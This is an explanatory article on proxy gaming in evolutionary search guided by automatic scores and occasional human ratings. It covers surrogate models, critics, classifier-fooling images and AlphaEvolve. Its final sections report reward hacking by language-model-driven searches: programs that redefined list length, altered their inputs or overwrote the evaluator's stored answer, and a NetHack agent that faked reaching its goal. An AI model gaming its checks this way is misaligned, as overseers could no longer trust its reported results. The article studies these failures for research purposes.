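# Proxy gaming under sparse human oversight in evolutionary search

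## Evolutionary search with an automatic score and occasional human ratings

Evolutionary search, or evolutionary computation, is a family of computer methods for solving problems, modeled on breeding. A program scores a population of candidate solutions, lets the better ones reproduce with changes, and repeats the process with the offspring. Engineers use it to design antennas and robot controllers, and artists use it to make images and music. The score is the program's only information about what its operator wants. Physics can supply the score for an antenna, but the real standard for a dress or a melody is somebody's opinion, and people tire long before the search is done. A common compromise is to use an automatic score most of the time and ask a person now and then. The known weakness of this approach is that a population bred for many generations under an automatic score can come to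 exploit errors in that score.

### The evolutionary loop

A string of 100 zeros and ones will do as an example of a candidate. The string might encode the colours and positions of the buttons on a screen. The string is then the genotype, and the screen, which someone can look at and judge, is the phenotype. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, describe the cycle that evolutionary algorithms share. In outline it runs like this:

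1. The program creates a population of candidates, often at random.
2. It gives each candidate a score, the fitness, which is supposed to measure how good the phenotype is.
3. It selects parents, and a higher fitness means a better chance of becoming one. Selection pressure is the strength of this preference: under high pressure only the top scorers reproduce.
4. It makes offspring. Mutation copies one parent and changes a few values at random; crossover, or recombination, combines values from two or more parents.
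5. The offspring replace some or all of the old population, whose size usually stays constant, and the program returns to step 2.

Selection depends only on fitness values. Eiben and Smith point out that it does not depend on how candidates are encoded, which makes the same selection methods easy to reuse on other problems. It also means that a point of fitness that comes from a scoring error counts as much as one that comes from a real improvement. The search makes progress as long as similar candidates have similar fitness, so that whatever raised a parent's score, including a scoring error, tends to raise its children's scores too.

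Evolutionary search can find designs that engineers don't expect. One antenna on NASA's ST5 spacecraft came from an evolutionary run that tested thousands of designs, many with structures an expert would be unlikely to draw. Eiben and Smith count this freedom from human preconceptions among the method's strengths, and it is a strength when the fitness function measures what the engineers care about. When the fitness function is poor, the same freedom lets the search find designs that score well for reasons nobody had in mind.

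### A person in place of the fitness function

In interactive evolutionary computation, a person's judgement replaces the fitness function when nobody can write one down. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on the method and traced it back to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 bred insect-like line drawings on a computer by picking the ones he liked. Later systems worked in much the same way. For example, SBART, a program for evolving abstract pictures, shows the user 20 images and breeds the next 20 from the user's favourites. Other researchers applied the technique to fitting hearing aids, composing melodies and lighting computer graphics.

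Fatigue limits both the population size and the number of generations in such a search. The population must stay small because the user has to see all the candidates on one monitor or, with sounds and films, remember them while comparing. Takagi puts the usual maximum number of generations at 10 or 20. A session with 20 candidates and 20 rounds of rating covers 400 candidates. A person who cannot tell two pictures apart will be content with either, so the search needs to reach a fairly wide region of good candidates rather than a single best point. Many tasks reach it in a few generations.

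Even so, rater fatigue has remained a problem. Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, still named it as the main issue. *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026), which evolves simulated creatures to match verbal descriptions, calls it a major bottleneck and replaces the human rater with a model that handles both images and text.

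### Nine candidates in a thousand

Suppose the population holds N candidates and a person rates n of them every t generations, where t is the rating interval. In all other generations, an automatic score determines which candidates reproduce.

In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues studied this arrangement with N = 100 and n = 9. The user picks the best of the nine, and the program scores every other candidate by its similarity to that pick. The program uses the same pick until the next rating, so with t = 20, a choice made at generation 0 determines the scores through generation 19. The researchers simulated the user, which let them repeat each run 30 times.

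Existing designs let the operator decide how often to give input. The *Evolutionary Algorithm for Drug Discovery Interim Design Report* (2014) allows ratings as often as every generation or as rarely as every 100 generations. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures* (2024), the engineer chooses the number of interactions and the program schedules them. The first comes after a third of the generations and the last comes with a sixth remaining, so in a run of 300 generations the engineer takes part between generations 100 and 250.

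In t generations the program produces N × t candidates and shows the person n of them, a share of n/(Nt). For N = 100, n = 9 and t = 10, that share is 0.9 per cent. It would be 9 per cent at t = 1 and 0.45 per cent at t = 20. Twenty rounds of rating, about as many as a person will tolerate, cover 200 generations at t = 10, and the person sees 180 of the 20,000 candidates. Many of the 20,000 are near-copies of one another, so the count overstates how much variety goes unseen. But each rating carries little information. Choosing one candidate from nine conveys at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and doesn't show why the person chose it.

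The automatic score may be a surrogate learned or interpolated from earlier ratings. It may instead come from an evaluator, which is a program or language model that scores each candidate directly. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) presents language-model judges as a way to automate and scale the core idea of interactive evolution.

### The proxy gap and proxy gaming

A few definitions make the problem precise. Human judgement, H, is the rating a person would give a candidate if asked. It is the real standard of the search, and it exists in principle for every candidate, including the 991 in a thousand that nobody looks at. The proxy score, P, is the automatic score that stands in for H when nobody is asked. With both on one scale, the proxy gap of a candidate x is

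G(x) = P(x) − H(x),

and the gap of a population is the average of G over its members.

A gap between P and H does harm when it differs between candidates and those differences pass from parent to child. If P is two points too high for every candidate, the ranking is the same as under H, and a program that selects by rank will choose the same parents. An exploit is a heritable feature that raises P without raising H. Suppose people judge page layouts by how easy they are to read, and the proxy score measures empty space. Some empty space helps the reader, but a mutation that squeezes all the text into one corner makes the page unreadable while leaving most of it empty. That layout gets a high P score, so it will have many children.

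Proxy gaming occurs when selection raises the proxy score without a matching rise in human judgement of the candidates. If ten generations of selection lift the average P from 5 to 8 but the average H only from 5 to 5.5, the gap between them grows from 0 to 2.5. In worse cases, H falls. *Janus* (2026) gives an example from protein engineering, with a laboratory measurement in place of H. The proxy was a model trained on variants close to the natural form of a fluorescent protein and then left unchanged. As selection moved the candidates away from the training data, their proxy scores rose to about 5.6 while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

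Proxy gaming does not require any intent to cheat. The mutation that squeezed the text into a corner was as random as any other. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) accordingly treats the gap as a property of the evaluator, whatever the intent of the system optimising against it. Random mutation is no longer the only source of variation, though. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites the candidate programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that reward hacking is a frequent failure in that system, and describes a program that redefined what the length of a list meant.

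*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term "proxy gaming". Much of the literature instead uses "reward hacking", which *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) defines in nearly the same way, as a gain in measured performance without a corresponding gain in the intended objective.

### Drift, premature convergence and inconsistent raters

A person who returns after ten generations and dislikes what is on the screen has not necessarily caught the population gaming its score.

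Genetic drift is one alternative explanation for apparent gaming. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) describes it as movement caused by small random steps that accumulate without any signal from fitness. Suppose half the population carries a bit that has no effect on P. If the program draws N parents at random, the share of carriers in the next generation has a standard deviation of √(0.25/N), which is 16 percentage points for N = 10 and 5 points for N = 100. In a small population, such a bit soon becomes universal or vanishes. *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (2019) notes that drift can fix bits at the wrong value, and Quiroz and colleagues chose a population of 100 partly to weaken the effect. Drift can look like gaming when people care about something that the proxy score ignores. If P ignores colour, every layout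 may end up brown while P rises for legitimate reasons. Repeated runs help to separate the two, since drift will produce brown in one run and green in the next, whereas selection favours the same exploit each time it arises.

Premature convergence is a different failure, and it is visible in the proxy score P. The population becomes nearly uniform before it has found anything good, so mutation and crossover have little variation to work with and P stops rising. In proxy gaming, P rises, often by a lot. The two can occur in sequence, when a population first finds an exploit and then converges on it.

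Human raters are another source of error. Takagi observes that people's preferences fluctuate and that they rate each generation relative to itself, so a 4 may mean different things in early and late rounds. Pei and Takagi add that ratings come in five or seven coarse steps, which hides real differences. The drug-discovery report cites earlier work by Shackelford and Corne in which users often made mistakes or lost concentration. Quiroz and colleagues imitated this unreliability by having their simulated user sometimes pick the second or third best candidate. Any of these problems can make a gap appear where there is none, because a single rating measures H imperfectly. But a careless rater errs in both directions, and Takagi reports simulations, with fluctuations measured on real people, in which the inconsistency had little influence on the search.

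### Noise and systematic error

The same distinction applies to the proxy score. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, separate two kinds of error that a fitness value can contain. One is noise, fresh at every evaluation and zero on average. The other is the error of an approximate model of the fitness, which is the same every time the program asks about the same candidate and does not average to zero. Both can go into one formula:

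P(x) = H(x) + b(x) + z,

where z is a new random draw at each scoring and b(x) is fixed for the candidate. Score x a total of m times and take the mean, and the standard deviation of the noise shrinks by a factor of √m: four scorings halve it, and a hundred reduce it to a tenth. The mean settles on H(x) + b(x). If a language model overrates long texts by one point, a thousand repeated scorings will establish that extra point very exactly.

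Selection can also build up b(x) over generations, because a candidate chosen as a parent for its large b(x) passes on the feature responsible. The luck of a high z isn't inherited, since each child gets its own draw. Large populations also reduce the effect of noise without any rescoring, as Jin and Branke explain, because they usually contain many similar candidates whose random errors offset one another. This protection is missing for systematic error, where it would matter most, because similar candidates tend to share that error.

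The remaining option is to check some candidates against the true standard, which here means asking people to rate them. Jin and Branke found that researchers very often assumed their approximate model was accurate and never used the original fitness function during the search, which risked making the search converge on the wrong solution.

### Goodhart's law and human judgement as a remedy

Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) uses the law to explain a problem that most people who run evolutionary searches have encountered. For example, when Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in simulated physics, he at first rewarded forward motion because he wanted creatures that walked, but he got tall, rigid bodies that fell forward.

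Practitioners usually respond to an exploit by patching the fitness function and rerunning the search, which may expose another. Lehman notes that these repairs happen before the final experiment and are rarely published. As a result, there are many anecdotes about proxy gaming but no good estimate of how often it happens.

Lehman proposed interactive evolution as one remedy, in which people, rather than a fixed formula, judge quality during the search. The chapter sets out a research agenda and does not test the idea. It acknowledges that users tire, so interactive evolution on any scale needs either many users or a surrogate that learns from the ratings. A surrogate is also a proxy score, with its own b(x). Lehman therefore treats scalable oversight, the efficient combination of easily computed proxies with occasional feedback that is harder to obtain, as a research problem, and warns that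 hurried human feedback has loopholes too. A cleaning robot evolved to please someone who only glances at the room might learn to hide the mess under the rug.

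## Scores built from a person's earlier ratings

The easiest surrogate to build uses the choices the person has already made. A program can measure how closely each new candidate resembles something the person liked, or it can fit a model to all the ratings so far and use its predictions as scores. A similarity score keeps the population close to what the person has seen, which can slow progress. A learned model tends to have the opposite problem, because it may give its highest scores to candidates unlike anything the person has rated, and evolutionary search is good at finding such candidates.

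### Similarity to the last choice

Quiroz and colleagues, whose user picks the best of nine candidates, measure similarity to the pick by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Their strings have 100 bits. With b for the picked string and d for the distance, candidate i gets

P(i) = 100 − d(b, i),

where 100 is the largest possible distance. The user's reasons for the pick play no part in the score.

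The test problem was Onemax, a standard exercise in which strings with more ones are better. The simulated user picks the string with the most ones, so H(i) is the number of ones in i, and the two scores are easy to compare.

Random strings have 50 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the best of nine will typically have 57 or 58. Suppose the pick has 58. An exact copy of it scores 100. The string of 100 ones, which is the best there is, differs from the pick at 42 positions and scores only 58. More generally, if a string shares k of the pick's 58 ones and has m ones where the pick has zeros, then

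P = 42 + k − m, and H = k + m.

A mutation that changes a 0 to a 1 always raises H by one point. It also raises P by one point at the 58 positions where the pick has a 1, but lowers P by one point at the 42 positions where the pick has a 0, so P favors the wrong value at those 42 positions.

Selection moves the population towards copies of the pick. If every candidate becomes a copy, the average P will have risen from about 50 to 100 and the average H from 50 to 58. This proxy gap is large but fairly harmless, because no candidate can score higher than the pick, which a person has seen and preferred to eight others. The population stagnates, whereas a worse scoring method might have let the gap keep growing. Further improvement depends on the next rating. Mutation and crossover keep producing strings with a few more ones than the pick, and the person can choose one of those if it reaches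 the screen.

When the user made a pick in every generation from a display of the top nine strings, the best string had 70 ones on average after 20 picks. Longer intervals between picks gave somewhat higher figures. An ordinary interactive search, in which the user rated all ten candidates in each of 20 generations, reached about the same level as picking in every generation but needed 200 ratings. Quiroz and colleagues count the difference as a tenfold reduction in feedback. The reduction is in decisions, since a user who makes 20 picks from displays of nine still has to look at 180 candidates.

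Because the search depends on one choice, a poor choice misdirects the whole population. When the researchers added random errors to the simulated user's counts (with a standard deviation of five ones), the result fell from 70 ones to 61.

They also tried asking for the worst candidate, w, as well as the best. The score then becomes

P(i) = 100 − d(b, i) + d(w, i).

Where the best pick b and the worst pick w hold the same bit, the two distances cancel whatever candidate i has there, so only the positions where b and w differ affect the score. Two picks from a random population agree at about half their positions, which leaves about half the string to genetic drift. In the experiments, the extra question helped slightly when the user answered it every generation and hurt when the user answered it only at long intervals. Drift at the unscored positions is one possible explanation, though the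 researchers did not test it.

For real designs, it is also hard to decide what counts as similar. Pei and Takagi point out that a plain distance treats all design parameters alike, although some matter much more to the user than others. In a screen layout, one bit might shift a shade of grey and another might hide the main button, yet each adds one to the Hamming distance. Measuring the phenotype can help. In earlier work on screen layouts, Quiroz and colleagues compared the visible colours of each panel with those of the one the user picked. But a user who picks a bluish panel for its neat arrangement will still get a population of bluish panels.

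Quiroz and colleagues describe a method by Lee and Cho that bases its scores on several ratings. The program sorts a large population into clusters of similar candidates, and the user rates the one at the centre of each cluster. The program then scores the other members by their distance from that centre. Because every part of the population has a rated candidate, one odd rating does less damage. The method still depends on candidates close to a good one being good, and Lee and Cho tested it without people.

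### Learning a model of the user

A learned model uses the whole history of ratings. In *Combating user fatigue in iGAs*, Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005) built one from simple choices. The user picks the best of a small group of candidates, and the program records that the winner beats the rest of the group. Several rounds give only a partial ordering, because many pairs have never been compared. The program uses the record of wins and losses to fill in the missing places and produce a complete ranking. A support vector machine, a standard method for fitting a function to examples, then learns to predict a candidate's rank from its features. The evolutionary search can apply the resulting function to candidates the user has never seen. The University of Illinois, describing the invention, calls the results "educated guesses of the user preferences".

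The guesses rest on very little data. Quiroz and colleagues calculate that ranking a population of 8 this way takes 7 contests, and that ranking a population of 100 would take 99, more than most users will tolerate. They add that with a small population, only the simplest version of the method, a linear one, is likely to train successfully. A linear score is a weighted sum of features and has no peak. If the weight on empty space is positive, more empty space always raises the score, so the highest score lies at the edge of the search space.

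Pei and Takagi describe the same shortage for neural networks. A network can in principle represent almost any relation between a design and its rating, but an interactive session yields too few ratings to train one accurately, and the session may end before the model is ready. One workaround is to keep models of past users and start with the one whose outputs best match the new user's first few ratings. This speeds up the early generations when the two users have similar tastes, but according to Quiroz and colleagues, it can hold the search back when their tastes differ.

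In *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006) tried to predict users' scores for designs of a tiny vibrating machine part. Four learned classifiers (nearest neighbours, a decision tree, a boosted decision tree and a support vector machine) were accurate in validation tests but less accurate on the users' test data, because people scored the designs so differently. Four hand-written fuzzy rules, which allow a statement such as "this part is too long" to be partly true, predicted the user's score correctly 77 per cent of the time. Kamalian and colleagues equate this with a 51 per cent saving in human effort.

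A predictor that is 77 per cent accurate on average can be much less accurate among the candidates that selection favours. Suppose one candidate in ten is good, and the predictor judges 77 per cent of the good candidates and 77 per cent of the bad ones correctly. Out of 1,000 candidates, it approves 77 of the 100 good ones and 207 of the 900 bad ones. Nearly three-quarters of the candidates that are approved and become parents are therefore bad.

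### Comparisons against scores

People find it easier to say which of two designs they prefer than to score each one. In *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models*, Hornby and Bongard (2012) asked whether a model should learn from comparisons too. Their system shows the user a grid of designs and stores each choice as an arrow from the preferred design to the rejected one. It can then train either of two models on these choices.

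The comparator is a set of three small neural networks that take the features of two designs and predict which one the user would prefer. It also learns from inferred preferences, on the assumption that a user who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Nine stated preferences that link ten designs in a chain therefore give an order for all 45 pairs.

The score predictor needs a number for every design, so the program sorts the designs into layers and gives each layer a score. The top layer holds all the designs that no other design has beaten. The program removes these, puts the newly unbeaten designs in the next layer, and repeats until none are left. The networks then learn to predict the scores from the features.

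The test task was to draw a square with four connected line segments. A simulated user graded each drawing on whether the ends met, the sides were equal, and the angles were right angles. The model guided a population of 75 drawings through 25 generations between displays, producing 1,875 scores for every 15 drawings shown on the screen. The baseline was ordinary interactive search, in which the user's selections were the parents of the next display. Hornby and Bongard ran each method 250 times.

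| Result for the square | Ordinary interactive search | Score predictor | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs reaching 80% of the best possible grade | 89.6% | 87.6% | 96.8% |
| Runs reaching 95% | 44.0% | 70.4% | 96.4% |
| Runs reaching 99% | 2.8% | 45.6% | 83.6% |
| Average rounds of choices to reach 95% | 62.7 | 42.8 | 23.0 |

The paper's headline claims, up to 2.7 times faster and 15 times more reliable, correspond to the last two rows. The reliability figure understates the comparator's result, since it reached 99 per cent about 30 times as often as the ordinary search. The averages appear to cover only successful runs, so they probably make the ordinary search look better than it was, because it failed to reach 95 per cent in more than half its runs. But the advantage depends on a demanding standard. At 80 per cent of the best grade, the score predictor was no more reliable than using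 no model, and people accept roughly that quality in many interactive tasks.

Hornby and Bongard say the comparator's main advantage is the growing number of derived preferences. The layers may also help explain its advantage. A drawing that the user once preferred to a very poor one, and never saw again, goes into the top layer with the best drawings of the session. The score predictor is then trained to give them all equal scores, although the user never judged them equal.

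It is hard to tell whether the gains would hold with real people. The simulated user applied a fixed formula and never made a mistake. A real person's mistake would spread, because the model infers further preferences from each stated one. In a chain of ten designs, for example, 25 of the 45 pairs depend on the middle link. The task also suited the models. Their inputs included the relative lengths of the sides and the angles between them, two of the three things the simulated user graded, although Hornby and Bongard stress that the models and the simulated user used different features. If a model were built to predict someone's taste in dresses, its inputs might not include the relevant qualities.

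### Beyond the rated candidates

Even a model with the right inputs and perfectly honest ratings can go wrong where it has no ratings. Let x be the amount of empty space in a page layout, on a scale from 0 to 6, and suppose that people's judgement of the layout is H = 6x − x². They dislike a crowded page (H = 0 at x = 0), like a moderately open one best (H = 9 at x = 3), and dislike an empty one (H = 0 again at x = 6). The first population happens to be crowded, so the ratings cover only x = 0, 1 and 2, where H is 0, 5 and 8. The straight line that fits these ratings best is

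P = 4x + 1/3.

P is within 0.7 points of each of the three ratings. At x = 3 it is 3.3 points too high, and at x = 6 it predicts 24.3 for a page that people would rate 0, so selection on P favors x = 6.

A more flexible model could fit a curve to the data, but ratings between 0 and 2 contain no information about where the curve turns down, so its predictions there depend on the form of the model. Some models will predict too low, which does little damage because selection avoids those candidates. Overestimates do more damage because selection favors the candidates that receive them.

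Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss this problem because they use held-out examples from the same source as the training data. After 25 generations of evolution under a model, the candidates may have little in common with the ones that trained it. A similarity score has some protection because its highest value always belongs to a candidate that the user picked, which isn't guaranteed with a learned model. Hornby and Bongard's only protection came from the display. A drawing with an undeserved high score was likely to reach the screen, where the user would pass it over and so supply the comparison that the model lacked.

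### Training a critic and evolving against it

Researchers tried to automate people's judgments of pictures long before good image-recognition software existed. Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, collected images from interactive sessions and trained five types of neural network to learn the user's preferences. The plan was for a network to then evolve similar images without the user. According to Norton, Heath and Ventura, in *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, the networks received every pixel of an image as input but had only the user's selections to learn from, so they had very large inputs and very few examples.

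In *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics* (Machado, Romero and Manaris, 2007), the networks learned their training images but did not generalise well. The best configuration had an error of 0.20 on new images, compared with 0.24 for random scores drawn from the same distribution as the training scores. The paper adds that even a network that reproduced the user's ratings would probably have led evolution back to the kinds of image the user had already bred.

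Machado and colleagues wanted a program that would keep changing its style, so they gave up on predicting ratings and trained a critic network on the simpler task of distinguishing famous paintings from the program's own images. They ran the experiment in rounds.

1. The researchers trained the critic on 3,322 paintings by artists such as Monet, Klee and Picasso, and on 3,500 random images from their program.
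2. The program evolved 50 images for 50 generations, with higher fitness for images that the critic classed as paintings.
3. The researchers added the 2,500 images from this run to the program's side of the training set, trained a new critic, and started again from the same initial population.

The critic never saw the pictures themselves. Its input was 41 measurements, such as average colour, fractal dimension and how well the image compressed. One output, O₁, stood for "painting" and the other, O₂, for "made by the program". The fitness was

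10 × ((1 + O₁ − O₂)/2)²,

which runs from 0 to 10, and the critic counted an image as a painting above 4.9.

The first critic was excellent by ordinary standards. Networks of its design misclassified only 0.6 per cent of held-out images on average, although some of those images had duplicates in the training set. Evolution still produced an image scoring above 4.9 in four generations and one scoring above 9 in ten. The low error rate did not prevent this because the researchers had measured it on a set of images that evolution was not sampling from.

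Machado and colleagues explain what happened using an example with two imaginary features. Suppose that paintings cluster around the point (4, 3) and the program's own images around (6, 4). A critic can separate them with the rule that anything with a first feature of 5.5 or less is a painting. The rule doesn't use the second feature, so an image at (0, 10) counts as a painting even though it is about 8.1 units from the centre of the paintings. The images that the program was supposed to leave behind are only about 2.2 units from that centre. Evolution can therefore meet the critic's rule completely while producing images that are further from paintings than the ones it started with.

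Retraining closed off what each run had found, but the next run found something else. In the eleventh round the population took 16 generations to pass a score of 4.9, compared with four in the first, though its best image still finished at almost 10. But the delay didn't grow steadily. In the fifth round the best image had reached only 1.43 after 20 generations, while in the tenth it had reached 9.84 after ten. The images looked clearly different from one round to the next, as the researchers had wanted. They report only one series of rounds, so the exact timings may depend a good deal on chance.

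The exploits were specific to the critic's measurements. After eleven rounds, networks that used only 18 of the 41 measurements had become worse at separating the program's images from paintings, with held-out errors up from 1.6 to 2.4 per cent. There was no such decline in networks that relied largely on other measurements, taken from separate parts of the picture. Evolution had disguised only the features that counted towards fitness, because the rest were not under selection.

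Retraining also made the critic stricter with real paintings. Between the first and eleventh rounds, the share it accepted fell from 99.7 to 96.9 per cent for a separate collection of masterpieces, and from 96.4 to 90.9 per cent for paintings from an internet image search. A third test used 278 images that people had evolved with the same program and submitted to a gallery as their favourites. The first critic accepted 18 per cent of them and the eleventh 10 per cent. Rejecting these images was correct by the critic's own standard, since the program had made them, but it shows that the critic's test for paintings was a poor guide to what people liked. Machado and colleagues did not have people rate the evolved images, so nobody knows how human judgement changed as the fitness rose.

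Later systems have also pitted evolution against a critic. *Understanding Aesthetic Evaluation using Deep Learning* (2020) mentions one by Blair in which evolving images and a neural-network critic adapt to each other.

### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

The best-known demonstration of evolution against a learned model is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which used two image classifiers trained on human labels rather than ratings. Both networks already performed well. LeNet recognised handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94 per cent, and AlexNet sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. An image's proxy score was the network's confidence that it showed, say, a starfish. This score stood in for a person's judgement of whether the image showed a starfish.

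Their program kept the best image so far for each class. At every step it mutated one of these images at random, had the network score the result, and replaced the stored image for any class in which the new one scored higher. The researchers ran the search with two encodings. The direct encoding mutated each pixel independently and produced images that looked like television static. The indirect encoding used a small evolving network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give symmetrical and repeating patterns.

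Within 50 generations, every run with the direct encoding, which evolves each pixel separately, produced images for all ten digits that LeNet classified with at least 99.99 per cent confidence, though none of them looked like digits. The direct encoding was less effective against AlexNet, where median confidence was only 21.6 per cent after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image above 99 per cent. In a quarter as many generations, the indirect encoding reached a median of 88.1 per cent, about the same as AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

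Nguyen and colleagues had reason to hope for recognisable pictures. On the website Picbreeder, people had used the same kind of indirect encoding to breed images by choosing the ones they liked, and many of the results were recognisable both to people and to AlexNet. The encoding could therefore produce such pictures, but it mostly did not when a network's confidence was used as the fitness. The comparison is informal, because Picbreeder users had different goals and no set list of objects, but it makes the scoring the most likely cause of the difference.

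Many of the evolved images contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on a white ground for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". A classifier only has to tell classes apart, so a feature that no other class shares can be enough, and selection did not favor images that included the rest of the object. Repeating elements also raised the score. When the researchers erased some of the copies from an image, the network's confidence often dropped a little.

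Their main explanation resembles the two-feature example. A classifier divides the space of all possible images among its classes, including vast regions that contain no photographs. An image deep inside the starfish region gets a confident label even if it is nothing like the starfish in the training set. The network estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. A low p(x), the probability of the image itself, would indicate that the label may be unreliable, but the network doesn't estimate p(x).

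Different networks shared some of these errors. When the researchers evolved images for one version of AlexNet and showed them to another, trained in the same way from a different random start, the second gave the same label 64 per cent of the time, but both were more than 99 per cent confident for only 6 per cent of the images. Averaging the confidence of three networks with different designs made exploitation harder but did not stop it. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with at least 90 per cent average confidence.

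Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the networks with the fooling images as a new class. They repeated this for LeNet until they had a series of 15 networks, and evolution still found new images that the last network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. For AlexNet, one retraining with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence that evolution could reach from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder in the fooling class, because it had partly learned to recognise the style of the encoding. If such a network were used as a fitness function, it would penalise good pictures as well as bad ones.

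The researchers themselves judged the images unrecognisable, though some made sense once a viewer knew the label. They also entered some of the images in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and exhibited them. The images failed as pictures of starfish and remote controls but were apparently quite good as art, so whether a proxy gap exists depends on what people would have been asked.

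These percentages describe networks from 2014 and earlier, so they are weak evidence of how easily evolution could exploit a current image model. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a model of which images are likely to occur would help, but such models did not yet work for large photographs. *Understanding Aesthetic Evaluation using Deep Learning* reports that by 2020 Bontrager and colleagues were evolving the input to a trained image generator, which then produced the pixels. Because the generator makes only the kind of image it learned to make, this keeps the search away from images that look like static, though a learned score can still misjudge natural-looking images. The same underlying error has also appeared in newer models outside image recognition, as in the protein experiment in *Janus*.

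## Scores computed by programs and language models

An evaluator can score candidates without learning from human ratings if its author decides in advance what counts as good and writes it down, either as a program that measures it or as instructions for a language model to judge it. This rule applies to every candidate from the first generation, so a shortage of ratings does not limit it as it would a learned surrogate. But people rarely manage to write down everything they want, and a search that runs for days produces thousands of candidates that the rule's author never imagined.

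### How AlphaEvolve works

In the best-known searches of this kind, the candidates are computer programs and a language model mutates them. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) traces the approach from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve and then to OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system. Google DeepMind uses AlphaEvolve to work on open mathematical problems and to make computing systems faster.

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies three things, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*. The problem statement explains the goal in ordinary language and becomes part of the language model's prompt. The initial program is usually a naive solution. The evaluation function returns one or more scores for each candidate, and AlphaEvolve cannot modify it. The search then repeats a short cycle, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes:

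1. The system draws programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. The language model replies with changes to the code.
3. The system runs the changed program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. Programs that work and score well enter the database, which supplies the next prompts.

The database serves as the population. AlphaEvolve can divide it into islands, groups that evolve separately, or organise it by MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into cells by a characteristic such as program length and keeps the best one in each cell. Both methods preserve diversity. An experiment takes thousands of calls to the language model, can last several days and may generate tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long.

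*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a simple example. The evolving part of the program proposes centres for a set of circles. The fixed evaluator rejects malformed output, computes the resulting radius r, and returns r as the score, sometimes minus a small penalty for numerical instability. A mathematician comparing two arrangements would also prefer the larger radius, so for this problem the proxy score P and human judgement H agree, provided the checking code is correct.

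Other mathematical conditions are harder to check. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports on a large set of problems tackled with AlphaEvolve, describes a "cheating phenomenon" that arose when an evaluator tested a global condition, such as positivity, only at separate points. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

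f(x) = cos²(10πx) − 0.5

equals 0.5 at all eleven test points and −0.5 halfway between them. It passes, although any mathematician would reject it on seeing the graph. An evaluator that called on a cheap language model for part of the check was another source of loopholes.

### Why a language model finds more exploits

Most random changes to a program break it. They can still lead to an exploit if every small step raises the score, which is how random changes to pixels produced the static-like images that fooled a digit classifier. Many exploits in code can't be reached this way because the intermediate programs don't score higher. For example, a program with only part of the code needed to redefine the length of a list usually crashes.

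Suppose an exploit requires ten particular code symbols in a row and gains nothing until all ten are in place. If a random mutation chooses each symbol from 50 possibilities, it will write the right ten about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. A language model chooses each symbol based on the earlier ones. If it chooses correctly half the time, it will get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts, and a run of 20,000 candidates will contain about 20 examples. These figures are illustrative, but they show why fluency in code matters so much for exploits that need several correct steps at once. The same fluency makes the method good at finding real improvements.

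*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of machine-learning systems that surprised their makers. One comes from Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch. He thinks that having a language model write code, then running the code to judge it, is particularly prone to reward hacking, probably more so than evolving a more restricted kind of object. Over time, he saw programs that altered their own inputs or returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected ordinary ones. One program found the correct answer that the evaluator kept in memory for comparison and changed it to something easier to match.

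This is one researcher's impression, and nobody seems to have tested it by comparing random mutation with a language model, using the same evaluator and the same number of candidates. Some supporting evidence comes from the computer game NetHack, although it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a single program learns by trial and error. Dharna and colleagues recount how Klissarov and colleagues gave an agent the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon, and added a reward based on a language model's assessment of progress in the game. The agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, but it did so without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters look like random characters until one looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code counted this as success. Earlier methods had not found the trick in the same environment.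 Klissarov and colleagues suspected that their method found it because it explored the game more effectively.

A language model may usually avoid exploits, since its prompt states what the user really wants, but selection can favor the rare exceptions. If one edit in a thousand contains an exploit and that edit gets the highest score, the program enters the database. Later prompts then show it to the model as an example of success, so the exploit can spread even to programs that do not descend from the first one to use it. Newer systems may also increase the number of attempts. In *AgenticEvolve*, the language model runs its own experiments between formal evaluations, whereas FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve by default produce each candidate with a single request.

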